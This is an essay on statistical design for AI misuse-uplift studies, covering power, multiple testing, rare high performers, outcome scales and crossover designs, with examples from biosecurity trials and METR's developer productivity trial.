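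None of the secondary tests was significant when Hong and colleagues counted all participants. Growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 5.9%. Among those who attended nearly every session, the p-value for that task was 2.5%, which a Bonferroni correction for four tasks would raise to 10%. The AI arm also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner (p = 2%), but this was one of five exploratory comparisons of speed, so the same correction gives 10%. Hong and colleagues write that LLM access "did improve" performance on this task. That is too definite, particularly since the success and speed results aren't independent, as both come from the same people growing the same cells.

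### When one outcome is enough, and when all are needed

The need for a correction depends on the claim. Suppose the five tasks were five unrelated kinds of attack, so that uplift on any one would be a serious concern. A developer who raises the alarm after any significant result has five opportunities for a false alarm, and needs a correction to keep the overall chance of one at 5%.

If the claim is that AI helps with all five tasks, every test must be significant, and no correction for multiple testing is needed. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) explains that there is only one way to succeed, so a lucky result on one task isn't enough to support the claim. If AI helps with four tasks but not the fifth, the claim is false, and it will be accepted only if the fifth test gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time.

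Requiring every test to succeed lowers a study's power. If each of five tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all five will succeed only 33% of the time if they are independent, or about 51% if the correlation between them is 0.5. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which deals with online experiments, therefore adjusts the miss rate instead of the false alarm rate when all tests must succeed. For an 80% chance that five independent tests all succeed, each needs about 96% power. With an effect of 0.70 standard deviations, that takes about 46 people per arm, compared with 25 for 80% power.

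An attack with several necessary steps doesn't call for this stricter claim, because the attacker may need help with only some of them. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 10% chance of completing the fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is 6.6%. An AI that raises only the fifth step's chance, to 50%, raises the overall chance to 33%. A rule that requires uplift on every step would not count this fivefold increase as uplift. Averaging the success rates across steps would understate it, since the mean rises only from 74% to 82%.

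For a sequence like this, the best primary outcome is completion of the whole sequence, as in the Active Site trial, although few participants may complete it. OpenAI couldn't measure completion directly because its five tasks involved different biological agents, but it could have preregistered each participant's lowest accuracy score across the tasks. Its marking scheme already worked roughly this way within each task. Walsh points out that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones.

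If uplift on any single task would be unacceptable, a developer who wants to show that a model is safe has to meet the all-tests standard, which means every non-inferiority test must pass at the 5% level, without correction for multiple testing. Each added outcome makes the model harder to clear, so the developer has a reason to leave out tasks where the model might fail the test, and no longer has one to pad the study with irrelevant metrics. Outsiders should therefore review the list of outcomes before the study begins.

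## Average effects and rare high performers

Uplift studies usually compare averages, but a small gain for everyone and a large gain for one person in fifty can produce the same average. The difference matters for misuse because a single capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. Marcus made this point about the OpenAI 2024 study, arguing that it would be "huge" if even one malicious expert managed to create a deadly pathogen. Paskov and colleagues also note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects.

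The objection applies mainly to average scores. If AI raises the average score for attack plans by 0.2 points, everyone may have written a slightly better plan that still wouldn't work, or a few people may have gone from a hopeless plan to a workable one. A success rate counts those few people directly, but a small study estimates it poorly.

In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues compared average scores with and without the model and confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons. They also tested whether specialists would rate at least 10% of the model-assisted work as expert-level or better. The share exceeded 10% for all four kinds of weapon, ranging from 19% (biological) to 69% (chemical). But this measure covers only work done with the model, so it can't show what the model added.

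Random assignment makes the difference between the two groups' averages an unbiased estimate of AI's average effect, regardless of who benefits. But researchers can't tell from this difference how many people benefited, because they never see the same person do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Even if the Active Site trial's success rates, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, were exactly right for all novices, AI might have helped nobody and hindered 1.4% of them, or helped 5.2% and hindered 6.6%.

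An average chosen in advance is also harder to cherry-pick than a single frightening example. When 77 people work for eight weeks, a researcher can probably find such an example afterwards.

### Rare people are easy to recruit and hard to detect

Suppose AI turns failure into success for 2% of novices and makes no difference to the rest. The chance that an AI arm of n people includes at least one such novice is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This chance is 79% for the Active Site trial's AI arm of 77 people and 40% for an arm of 25.

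If AI raised the success rate from a baseline of 6.6% to 8.6%, a study would need about 2,200 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At the Active Site trial's average cost per participant, that study would cost more than $50 million. In an AI arm of 77 people, about five would succeed without needing the AI and one or two would succeed because of it, and their results would look the same.

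Even if nobody in a study succeeds, a small share of people may also be able to do the task. If a proportion p of people can do it, the chance that all n participants fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no successes among 77 people, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, so up to 40 of 1,000 similar people might succeed.

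| People tested, with no successes | Highest success rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 12% |
| 77 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule assumes that the participants are a random sample of the population of interest, so seventy-seven failures by undergraduates don't limit what a trained virologist could do.

### What one outstanding result shows

If a study's only success is in the AI arm, that doesn't show that AI caused it, because random assignment would put a lone success there about half the time even if AI made no difference. A control arm with no successes also doesn't show whether that person would have succeeded without AI. By the rule of three, 76 failures in the control arm are compatible with a baseline success rate of about 4%, and at that rate an AI arm of 77 would produce about three successes without any help from AI.

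A single success is strong evidence of uplift only if it would have been nearly impossible without AI. If one novice in 10,000 could do the task unaided, the chance of seeing at least one success among 77 would be 0.8%. But showing that the baseline is that low would take about 30,000 unaided attempts with no successes, so researchers would have to rely on expert judgement. That judgement can be far off, as when the median virologist overestimated the Active Site trial's control rate more than fourfold.

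Randomization balances the arms on average, but it can easily put most of the strong participants in one arm of a single study. If four of 50 participants are exceptionally able, they split evenly between the arms only 39% of the time, and all four end up in the same arm 11% of the time. A significance test accounts for this possibility, but simply checking which arm produced the best plan does not.

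In the Active Site trial, 12 people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 in the control arm. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in education overall (p = 0.256), and with so many characteristics compared, this imbalance may well be due to chance. But they balanced the arms only on morning or afternoon attendance, for logistical reasons. A trial that depends on a few strong participants should also balance its arms on ability.

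### Comparing the top of each arm

To look for uplift among high performers without deciding in advance who they are, researchers can compare quantiles instead of averages. The quantile treatment effect at the 90th percentile is the score that 10% of the AI arm exceeds, minus the score that 10% of the control arm exceeds. This difference isn't the effect on any particular person, because AI may change who reaches the top. Researchers can also compare the average scores of the top tenth of each arm, or the variances of the two arms, since an AI that greatly helps a few people spreads the scores out.

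These methods work better than a comparison of averages for some effects and worse for others. The table compares two hypothetical AI systems that both raise the average score by 0.1 standard deviations. One adds 2 standard deviations for a random 5% of people and nothing for the rest, while the other adds 0.1 for everyone. The figures show roughly how many people each arm needs for 80% power, assuming that scores without AI follow a bell curve.

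| What researchers compare | AI helps 5% of people a lot | AI helps everyone a little |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1,350 | 1,240 |
| 90th percentile | 1,080 | 3,600 |
| Average of the top tenth | 480 | 4,600 |
| Variance | 900 | No difference to detect |

Comparing the top tenth of each group takes about a third as many participants as comparing averages if AI greatly helps a few people, but nearly four times as many if it helps everyone equally. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which pattern they are looking for. Even the best method in the table needs far more people than almost any misuse study has had.

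With 25 people per arm, the top tenth is two or three people, so one lucky participant can change the result. Variance estimates are just as imprecise. If the two arms had identical sample variances, the 95% confidence interval for their ratio would run from 0.44 to 2.3. A larger variance in the AI arm could also mean that AI had badly misled some people, so researchers would still need to check whose performance changed and in which direction.

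Researchers can use extreme-value methods to estimate scores higher than any in the study. They fit a curve to the highest observed scores, then extend it to estimate, for example, what the best person in 1,000 would achieve. Engineers use similar methods to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from less than a century of records. The estimate depends on the curve's shape parameter, which determines how quickly the probability of higher scores falls.

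If researchers fit the curve to the top fifth of 77 scores (about 15 people) and estimate a shape parameter of zero, the 95% interval for that parameter is about −0.5 to +0.5. The best person in 1,000 would score 1.9 units above the cutoff for the top fifth if the parameter is −0.5, and 26 units above it if the parameter is +0.5. A unit is the scale of the fitted curve, which is the average distance above the cutoff when the shape parameter is zero. This extrapolation is too uncertain to support a decision to release or withhold a model.

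### Why subgroups need so many people

Another approach is to test whether AI helps some identifiable group, such as people with prior laboratory experience, more than others. Statisticians call a difference in effect between two groups an interaction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* singles out interactions as an area where power is especially important.

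An interaction is the difference between the effects in two groups, such as strong participants and everyone else. If the two groups are equal in size, each group's estimated effect has a standard error √2 times that of the whole study. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again, so it doubles in total. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect, and an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many. If the strong group is only a tenth of the participants, an interaction as large as the average effect takes 11 times as many people instead of four.

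Hong and colleagues looked for interactions in the Active Site trial only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

| Characteristic | p-value for a difference in AI's effect |
|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with LLMs | 0.12 |
| YouTube searches during the trial | 0.38 |

None of these interactions is significant, but the trial could reliably have detected only a very large one. If participants were split into halves by one of these characteristics, the standard error of the difference in effects would be about 16 percentage points, so the trial would have 80% power only if the effects differed by about 44 points or more. The effects would differ by that much if, for example, AI raised success by 36 points in one half and lowered it by 8 points in the other.

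Another problem with the YouTube result is that people made those searches after being given or denied AI. AI access may have changed how much they searched, so people who searched a lot in one arm aren't comparable to those who did in the other. The researchers planned the other three tests before they knew who was in which arm.

The results don't show that AI makes nonverbal reasoning matter less, even though reasoning scores significantly predicted success only in the control arm. People with higher scores were significantly more likely to grow cells in the control arm (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.020), but not in the AI arm (odds ratio 1.84, p = 0.075). The two odds ratios are nearly the same, and a direct test of the difference between them gives p = 0.90.

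Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to grow cells, and took this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy use could still have helped considerably. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

The trial recruited only novices, so even a much larger version would reveal little about experts. Participants averaged about 5 on a 30-point scale of biology experience.

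### Whether experts matter more than novices

Some people concerned with biosecurity think uplift studies focus too much on novices. An expert knows what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and may be held back by only one or two gaps that AI could fill. If better models help experts before novices, uplift among novices is a late warning. Some past attackers were also highly trained. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

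In the OpenAI 2024 study, GPT-4 raised experts' average accuracy by 0.63 points more than students'. This seems to fit the argument, but the difference is another interaction. If participants' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points in every group, the standard error of the difference would be 0.60 points, and chance could easily explain the result.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would carry out a mass-casualty attack given the means, a country of 300 million people has 300 potential attackers, while its 200,000 biologists with PhDs include 0.2 on average. Raising novices' chance of success by 1 percentage point would then add three successful attacks, and raising experts' chance by 50 points would add 0.1. Expert uplift would still matter more if an expert's attack did over 30 times as much damage. That might be true of an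 expert who could design a new pathogen, but an uplift study can't test it.

Experts may also gain less from AI because they can already do more without it, and AI may be narrowing the gap between novices and experts. Scale Labs, which took part in Zhang's study of computer-based biology problems, reports that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks. The Active Site trial suggests that this doesn't carry over easily to the laboratory.

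These replies are good reasons to keep studying novices, but they don't justify leaving experts out. Novice trials provide almost no evidence about how much AI helps an expert who lacks one skill, and Amazon's study excluded skilled users by design. In his essay for METR, Righetti argues that researchers should start piloting studies of expert uplift now, because low-probability, high-consequence attacks may depend on that uplift. He expects these studies to be substantially harder than novice trials. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success at novel research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

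### Ways to study strong participants

Researchers could give many volunteers a short test and admit only the top scorers to the trial. Suppose, as before, that the AI helps 2% of novices, and that a perfect test puts all of them in the top tenth, along with the 6.6% who would succeed anyway. Success in that tenth would rise from 66% to 86%, and detecting the rise would take 53 people per arm instead of 2,200. If the test put only half of each group in the top tenth, success there would rise from 33% to 43%, and the trial would need about 290 people per arm. The researchers would then have to screen nearly 6,000 volunteers. Amazon invited over 7,000 people to find its 527 participants, so screening on that scale is possible. But a screened trial no longer estimates the effect on novices in general, and a poor test would exclude people the AI would have helped.

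Recruiting extra experts is simpler because their qualifications are already known. It makes the estimate for experts more precise but the estimate for everyone else less precise. The average over the combined sample would also not represent any real population unless the researchers reweighted it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some studies recruit too many knowledgeable participants by accident, because company employees and people with security clearances may know more than many attackers would. Researchers should therefore record participants' training and experience with AI, and report results for experts and novices separately.

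Retesting people with outstanding results is a more direct way to find out whether AI explains their performance. Researchers could give the top scorers from both arms several new tasks of similar difficulty and randomly choose which ones they do with AI, as in a crossover design. Someone who succeeded at all four tasks with AI and none of four without it would provide strong evidence, since chance alone would produce that split one time in 70. The analysis should exclude the original scores, because top scorers were selected partly for good luck. This method shows whether AI helps those individuals, but not how common such people are. It is impractical for tasks that take weeks, and it would give the most practice in dangerous work to the people who are best at it.

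Detailed case studies need the fewest people. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend following all participants closely. Researchers who do this with a strong participant might see the AI supply a step that the person had tried and failed to find elsewhere, which would be a reason to retest the person or add a safeguard. Close observation wouldn't show how often AI does this or whether the person needed the AI.

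## Outcome scales, floor effects and ceiling effects

Researchers can score participants by whether they finish a task, how far they get or how long they take, and this choice can affect a study's power as much as the number of participants does. In the Active Site trial, slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI than without it, yet the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

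### Pass marks that nearly everyone misses or reaches

Suppose the quality of people's work follows a bell curve, and an AI system improves everyone's work by 0.4 standard deviations. A study with 76 people per arm has about an 80% chance of detecting this if it compares average scores. If it records only who passed, its power depends on the pass mark. The table gives the power of Fisher's exact test for five pass marks, from very hard to very easy.

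| Pass rate without AI | Pass rate with AI | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 19% | 38% |
| 42% | 58% | 54% |
| 81% | 90% | 38% |
| 95% | 98% | 10% |

The AI helps equally in every row, but how many more people pass because of it depends on the pass mark. When the pass mark is in the middle, many people are just short of it, and the AI helps about 16 more in 100 pass. When it is very high, most people are so far below it that the AI helps only 3 more in 100 pass, which is a floor effect. When it is very low, nearly everyone would pass without the AI, which is a ceiling effect.

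Even the best pass mark loses information, because it treats someone who barely failed the same as someone who never started. By the bell-curve formula, reaching 80% power would take 77 people per arm with the full scores, about 120 with the middle pass mark, and about 480 with the hardest or easiest.

A ceiling is worse than a floor in that it limits how large an effect the AI can show. On a hard task, a very capable AI can still show a large effect by helping many people succeed. But if 72 of 76 people in the control arm succeed, the difference isn't significant even if all 76 people in the AI arm succeed (p = 6%).

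Strict marking can also make an effect look larger than it is. Several benchmarks in Zhang's study used questions that require picking out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. If the judgements are independent, someone who judges each of eight statements correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right only 17% of the time. At 90% per statement, they get the whole question right 43% of the time, a 2.6-fold increase. The fourfold increase in accuracy that Zhang reports may therefore partly reflect the marking.

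### How OpenAI's scoring rules worked

In its 2024 study, OpenAI gave participants who missed an early step no accuracy points for later steps in that category, because a real attempt would have failed at that point. The score therefore reflects how far an attempt would get, but it also depends heavily on which steps the AI helps with.

Suppose a task has five steps worth 2 points each, and people have an independent 80% chance of getting each step right. If a mistake forfeits all later points, the average score is 5.4. An AI that guarantees success on the first step raises the average by 1.3 points, while one that guarantees success on the last step raises it by less than 0.2. Both raise the chance of completing all five steps from 33% to 41%, so one of two equally dangerous AIs appears about eight times as helpful as the other. If graders instead gave 2 points for every correct step, regardless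 of earlier mistakes, each AI would raise the average by 0.4 points.

OpenAI also counted how many people reached various thresholds on this scale. It found the analyses at 9 and 10 useless because so few people scored that high, except on the task about generating ideas. If none of 25 people reach a threshold without AI, at least five of 25 must reach it with AI for Fisher's exact test to give a significant result.

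At thresholds of 7 and 8, experts with GPT-4 did somewhat better than experts without it, but the differences weren't significant. The similar results at both thresholds are mildly reassuring, since a conclusion that held at only one would be suspect. OpenAI also repeated its comparison of scores using the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only their rank order and so doesn't assume that going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9. The result was the same.

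### Milestones in the Active Site trial

Success on the core sequence was near the floor in both arms, but success at growing cells was in the middle of the range, at 69% with AI and 55% without it. The trial could therefore detect a smaller effect on growing cells. For 80% power, AI would have had to multiply the odds of success by about 2.5 for growing cells and about 4 for the core sequence. Active Site makes the same point in its summary but concedes that single tasks are "less direct proxies for end-to-end success".

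Hong and colleagues also registered a milestone for each task, an easier pass mark meant to give credit for partial progress. The table shows how many people reached each milestone, out of 76 in the control arm and 77 in the AI arm.

| Task | Reached milestone (control, AI) | Succeeded (control, AI) | Successes as a share of those reaching the milestone (control, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 49, 58 | 42, 53 | 86%, 91% |
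| Assembling DNA | 18, 22 | 14, 12 | 78%, 55% |
| Producing the virus | 10, 10 | 9, 14 | Not meaningful |
| Measuring RNA | 7, 14 | 5, 8 | 71%, 57% |

None of the milestone differences was significant. Most milestones came too late in the task for many people to reach, so measuring them did little to reduce the floor effect.

More people in the AI arm succeeded at the virus production task than reached its milestone, so the milestone wasn't a necessary step. The milestone was based on the share of cells that had taken up the supplied DNA, and success on the amount of virus produced.

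### The 22 steps and the ordinal model

For a finer measure, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks into 22 steps, starting with a participant's own report of having begun. The AI arm was behind only at the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17 steps, which matches the number in the three core tasks.)

These results are even less independent than those on OpenAI's five tasks. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task is also counted as reaching the first four, so a group that leads at an early step tends to lead at later ones. The 22 steps are therefore closer to four independent pieces of evidence, one per task.

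An ordinal model handles the overlap within a task by giving each participant one result, the furthest step reached. It keeps the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally far apart. Hong and colleagues fitted a separate model to each task, of the form

log-odds of reaching step k or beyond = ease of reaching step k + effect of AI,

where the last term applies only to the AI arm. Each step has its own ease, but the effect of AI is the same at every step. Suppose 80% of the control arm start a task, 50% get halfway and 10% finish. If AI multiplies the odds by 1.5 throughout, those figures become 86%, 60% and 14%.

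An ordinal model has more power because it estimates one effect shared across the steps. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success. If researchers record only completion and 6.6% finish without AI, a study needs about 315 people per arm for 80% power. If they use an ordinal model and participants are spread evenly over six levels of progress, it needs about 80.

The trial's four models gave posterior probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped people get further, meaning that the odds ratio was above 1. These probabilities don't show that the benefit was large or that AI increased completion. The assumption that AI had the same effect at every step also fits the DNA assembly data poorly, because the AI arm led at every step except the most important one.

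### Time to success

Researchers can also get more information from a pass mark by recording when each person reached it. Hong and colleagues compared the average time to success over 53 days, counting anyone who had not succeeded by the end as taking all 53 and adjusting for people who left early. For growing cells, the average was 39.3 days in the control arm and 33.3 in the AI arm, a difference of six days (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days, p = 0.02).

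The six-day difference in average time partly reflects the difference in success rates, because each additional success replaces a 53 in the average with a smaller number. A rough calculation from the success counts suggests that this explains more than half of the six days. The time result is therefore largely a restatement of the difference between 55% and 69%, and it doesn't show that successful participants with AI were six days faster than successful participants without it.

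Measuring completion time didn't help with the core sequence either, because nearly everyone failed and was counted as taking the full period. The average was 51.9 days without AI and 52.0 days with it.

Measuring time to success may be more useful near a ceiling. About four in five people in each arm eventually passed the pipetting task, but half the AI arm had passed after about two days and half the control arm after about three. A log-rank test, which compares the arms' success rates over time, gives a one-sided p-value of 1.6%. Comparing average times gives 36%, partly because the people who never passed add so many days to the average. The researchers' plan for analysing time didn't include this task.

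### Choosing a flattering scale

Analysts who choose a scale after seeing the data can often find one that favours their conclusion. In the Active Site trial, they could report the same novices' cell-culture results in at least four ways.

| Measure for growing cells | Control arm | AI arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 55% | 69% | 5.9% |
| Milestone | 64% | 75% | 9.9% |
| Average time, up to 53 days | 39.3 days | 33.3 days | 2% (two-sided) |
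| Median time, with log-rank test | 45 days | 31 days | 1.2% |

An analyst could report that AI saved novices two weeks or that it made no significant difference to success, depending on whether they wanted to alarm or reassure people. If AI had no effect and four measures had pairwise correlations of 0.8, an analyst who picked the measure with the most significant result would get a false positive about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

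Small changes to a cut-off can have the same effect. The registered milestone for producing the virus required more than 25% of cells to have taken up the DNA, and ten people in each arm reached it. The step analysis lowered the cut-off to 5%, and the AI arm did better on that measure. There may have been good reasons for the change, but Hong and colleagues call the step analysis exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the milestones.

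Registering the scale, its cut-offs and the test in advance prevents this kind of choice. A developer could still register a task that is far too hard or too easy, so reviewers should also ask for pilot results. A pass rate of roughly 30% to 70% without AI is a reasonable target. Registering several pass marks of increasing difficulty would give some protection if the pilot was misleading.

### Whether partial progress counts as uplift

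The more basic objection to partial-progress measures is that an attacker who completes four steps out of five has no weapon. A chatbot may encourage people to start a task, or order materials sooner, without bringing them closer to finishing. In the Active Site trial, people with AI submitted their first requests for DNA-assembly materials sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates.

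Hong and colleagues reply that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, and that eight weeks was too short to find out. Their milestone results support this for growing cells, where the AI arm led at the milestone and also had more successes. For assembling DNA, the AI arm had four more people at the milestone but two fewer successes. That reversal could easily be chance, but it is also plausible that AI helps weaker participants reach a stage they would not otherwise have reached, and that they then fail at the next one.

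Progress can substitute for completion as an outcome only if the extra progress that AI causes leads to extra completions. This may not hold even if progress predicts completion among people in general.

Partial measures are valuable when nobody finishes the task, because researchers would otherwise learn almost nothing. In Anthropic's planning trials, for example, graders used a detailed rubric of key steps. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which nobody produced a complete protocol, but participants using that model made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6.

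Converting such a score into a risk requires an assumption about how failures are distributed. If they occurred at random, the chance of a plan having none would be about 1.4% with an average of 4.3 failures and 0.14% with an average of 6.6, a tenfold difference. If every plan failed at the same few difficult steps, fewer failures elsewhere might not raise the chance of success. Researchers could show which case applies by publishing how many participants failed at each step, with the steps described only in general terms.

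A longer trial could settle whether steps reached or completion is the better measure. After the first eight weeks, researchers could let both arms continue and register the prediction that participants who had reached the same step would finish at the same rate with or without AI. If they did, an early lead in steps would be good evidence of later uplift. Completion would be the better measure if the extra participants who had reached that step in the AI arm got no further.

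If about 80% of participants who reach a milestone go on to finish, such a trial needs about 60 people in each arm to reach the milestone to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. If only a quarter of participants get that far, the trial must enroll about 250 people per arm, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

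## Getting more precision from the same participants

Even with a good outcome scale, differences in participants' ability add a lot of noise. Researchers can reduce this noise without recruiting more participants by balancing the arms on ability, adjusting for ability in the analysis, or having everyone work both with and without AI.

### Balancing the arms and adjusting for ability

In stratified randomization, researchers sort volunteers into groups called strata, for instance by their scores on a short test, and then assign people at random within each stratum. Both arms get a similar mix of strong and weak participants, so only differences within strata add noise:

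variance of the difference = σ²(1 − S) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where S is the share of the variance in final scores that the strata explain. The analysis has to take the strata into account, or the calculated standard error will be too large.

Suppose the test explains 30% of the variance in final scores, a correlation of about 0.55. Splitting volunteers into a top and a bottom half discards some of that information, so the halves explain only 19%. This improves precision as much as adding about 24% more participants. Splitting them into quarters explains 26%, which is equivalent to adding about 35% more. Small studies can't use many more strata than this, because three variables with four levels each would create 64 strata for a study of 50 people.

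Covariate adjustment uses the full test score. Researchers fit a regression that predicts each person's result from the test and from which arm they were in. If the AI arm happened to score 0.3 standard deviations higher on the test, it would be expected to lead by about 0.16 on the final task even if the AI did nothing, and the regression subtracts that lead. The variance becomes

σ²(1 − R²) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

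where R² is the share of variance that the test explains. With an R² of 0.30, the variance falls to 70% of its original value. Recruiting 43% more people would have the same effect, since 1/0.70 is 1.43.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting information about participants before randomization, including their experience with AI and performance on a practice task. For studies with fewer than 500 people, it also recommends blocked randomization within strata, which means shuffling a fixed number of AI and control places in each stratum.

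The Active Site trial did little of this. It stratified only by session, and Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session, too late to stratify by the answers.

The trial probably lost little precision by not adjusting for nonverbal reasoning. Nonverbal reasoning predicted who in the control arm grew cells, but if its odds ratio of 1.95 is for a one-standard-deviation rise in reasoning, the test explains only roughly 10% of the variance in who succeeded. Adjusting for it would have improved precision about as much as adding 17 participants. An equally strong predictor would explain only about 3% of the variance in who finished the core sequence, because when very few people finish, most of the able people fail too.

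Adjustment can also reduce precision in a small study, because the regression has to estimate the influence of every variable. With 20 participants, adjusting for five variables that predict nothing increases the variance of the estimated effect by about 42% on average, so five variables have to explain at least 29% of the variance in the outcome to be worth including. With 50 participants, the increase is 12%. Researchers should therefore choose one or two strong predictors in advance.

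### Letting everyone work with and without AI

The largest gains come from comparing people with themselves. In a crossover design, each participant does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and a random half start with AI. If N people take part and their two scores have a correlation of ρ,

variance of the average difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N.

Splitting the same N people into two equal arms gives a variance of 4σ²/N. With a correlation of 0.5, the crossover's variance is a quarter of that, so it needs a quarter of the participants. The next table compares the designs using the same 30% test and that correlation.

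| Design | Minimum detectable effect with 50 people | People needed to match a simple study of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, no adjustment | 0.70 | 100 |
| Stratified by halves of the test | 0.63 | 81 |
| Stratified by quarters of the test | 0.61 | 74 |
| Adjusted for the test score | 0.59 | 70 |
| Everyone works with and without AI | 0.35 | 25 |

Part of the crossover's advantage comes from each person doing two tasks. But if people did both tasks in the same arm and researchers averaged their scores, matching the simple study's precision would still take 75 people. The crossover's advantage also grows with the correlation. It needs 40 people if the correlation is 0.2, but only 10 if it is 0.8.

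The main danger in a crossover is carryover, which happens when AI teaches people something that they still know when they have to work without it. Starting half the participants with AI and half without cancels out the improvement that people usually get from practice, but it doesn't cancel out carryover. Suppose AI raises scores by 0.5 standard deviations, and people who used it first keep a 0.3 standard deviation advantage on their second task. The crossover would then estimate an effect of 0.35. Underestimating the effect is the dangerous error in a safety study, and here it happens because AI has given people a lasting skill.

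Researchers can test for carryover by checking whether people who started with AI did better over both tasks combined. This test has little power because it compares different people. With 50 participants, the smallest carryover it could reliably detect is about 1.2 standard deviations, more than three times the uplift the study can detect. Researchers who suspect carryover can analyze only each participant's first task, which turns the study into an ordinary two-arm comparison with a minimum detectable effect of 0.70 standard deviations. A crossover is hardly possible for long laboratory tasks, because participants can't unlearn skills such as growing cells.

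Crossovers also change who learns dangerous material. A simple study of 100 people gives the AI to 50 of them, and each person does one task. The equivalent crossover gives it to 25 people, who do two tasks each, so there are half as many exposures but each participant learns more. That seems a good trade if the tasks are unrelated, but it is a bad one if they are steps towards the same weapon. OpenAI avoided that combination in its 2024 study.

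### Why many tasks are not many people

If two tasks per person are better than one, it is tempting to give ten people twenty tasks each and report 200 results. When each person stays in one arm, those results contain much less information than 200 people would provide, because one person's results are correlated. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in results that comes from lasting differences between people. With m tasks per person, the variance is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor called the design effect:

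design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation.

Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. The table shows this number for ten people and an intraclass correlation of 0.3.

| Tasks per person | Results | Design effect | Equivalent independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.2 | 23 |
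| 20 | 200 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30.7 | 33 |

However many tasks these ten people do, they can't provide more information than about 33 independent results would. The same formula gives a design effect of 3 for RAND's teams of three, because teammates shared a score and so had an intraclass correlation of 1.

Randomizing tasks within each person avoids most of this loss, because a person's general ability then affects both conditions equally. But AI may still help some people more than others. If the true effect has a standard deviation of ω across people, then with N participants the variance of the estimated average effect includes a term ω²/N, which only adding more people can reduce.

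### METR's trial of 16 developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that randomized tasks in this way. The participants were 16 programmers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, at about two hours per task. When they used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

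Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. This gap is also a reason not to measure uplift by asking participants how much AI helped them.

METR's study could produce a clear result with only 16 developers because each of them worked under both conditions. If METR had instead assigned eight developers to each arm, and the intraclass correlation were 0.3, the 246 tasks would have provided only as much information as about 46 independent tasks.

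The forecasts also improved precision. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they explained 35% to 41% of the variance. Adjusting for a forecast that accurate improves precision as much as adding 53% to 69% more tasks, although the gain in METR's analysis may have been different because it used the logarithm of time. The adjustment also reduced the estimated slowdown from 34%, the difference in raw average times, to 19%, because, judging by the forecasts, the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition were slightly harder. That change is large enough to raise the question of whether the result depends on the method, and Becker and colleagues report that other estimators also show a slowdown.

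The estimate is less certain for developers in general. Suppose the published interval reflects only variation between tasks, and AI's true effect differs between developers with a standard deviation of about 20%. Accounting for the differences between developers would widen the interval to between 1% shorter and 43% longer. The tasks may also have affected one another, because developers chose their order after learning which ones allowed AI and sometimes worked on several at once.

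METR then tried to repeat the experiment but ran into a selection problem, which variance formulas don't cover. The second trial began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, and METR considers its data an unreliable signal (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). According to the commentary *METR's developer productivity research (2026)*, developers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). It thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, and that the speedup could be much larger than these estimates because the developers and tasks that gained most may be missing from the data.

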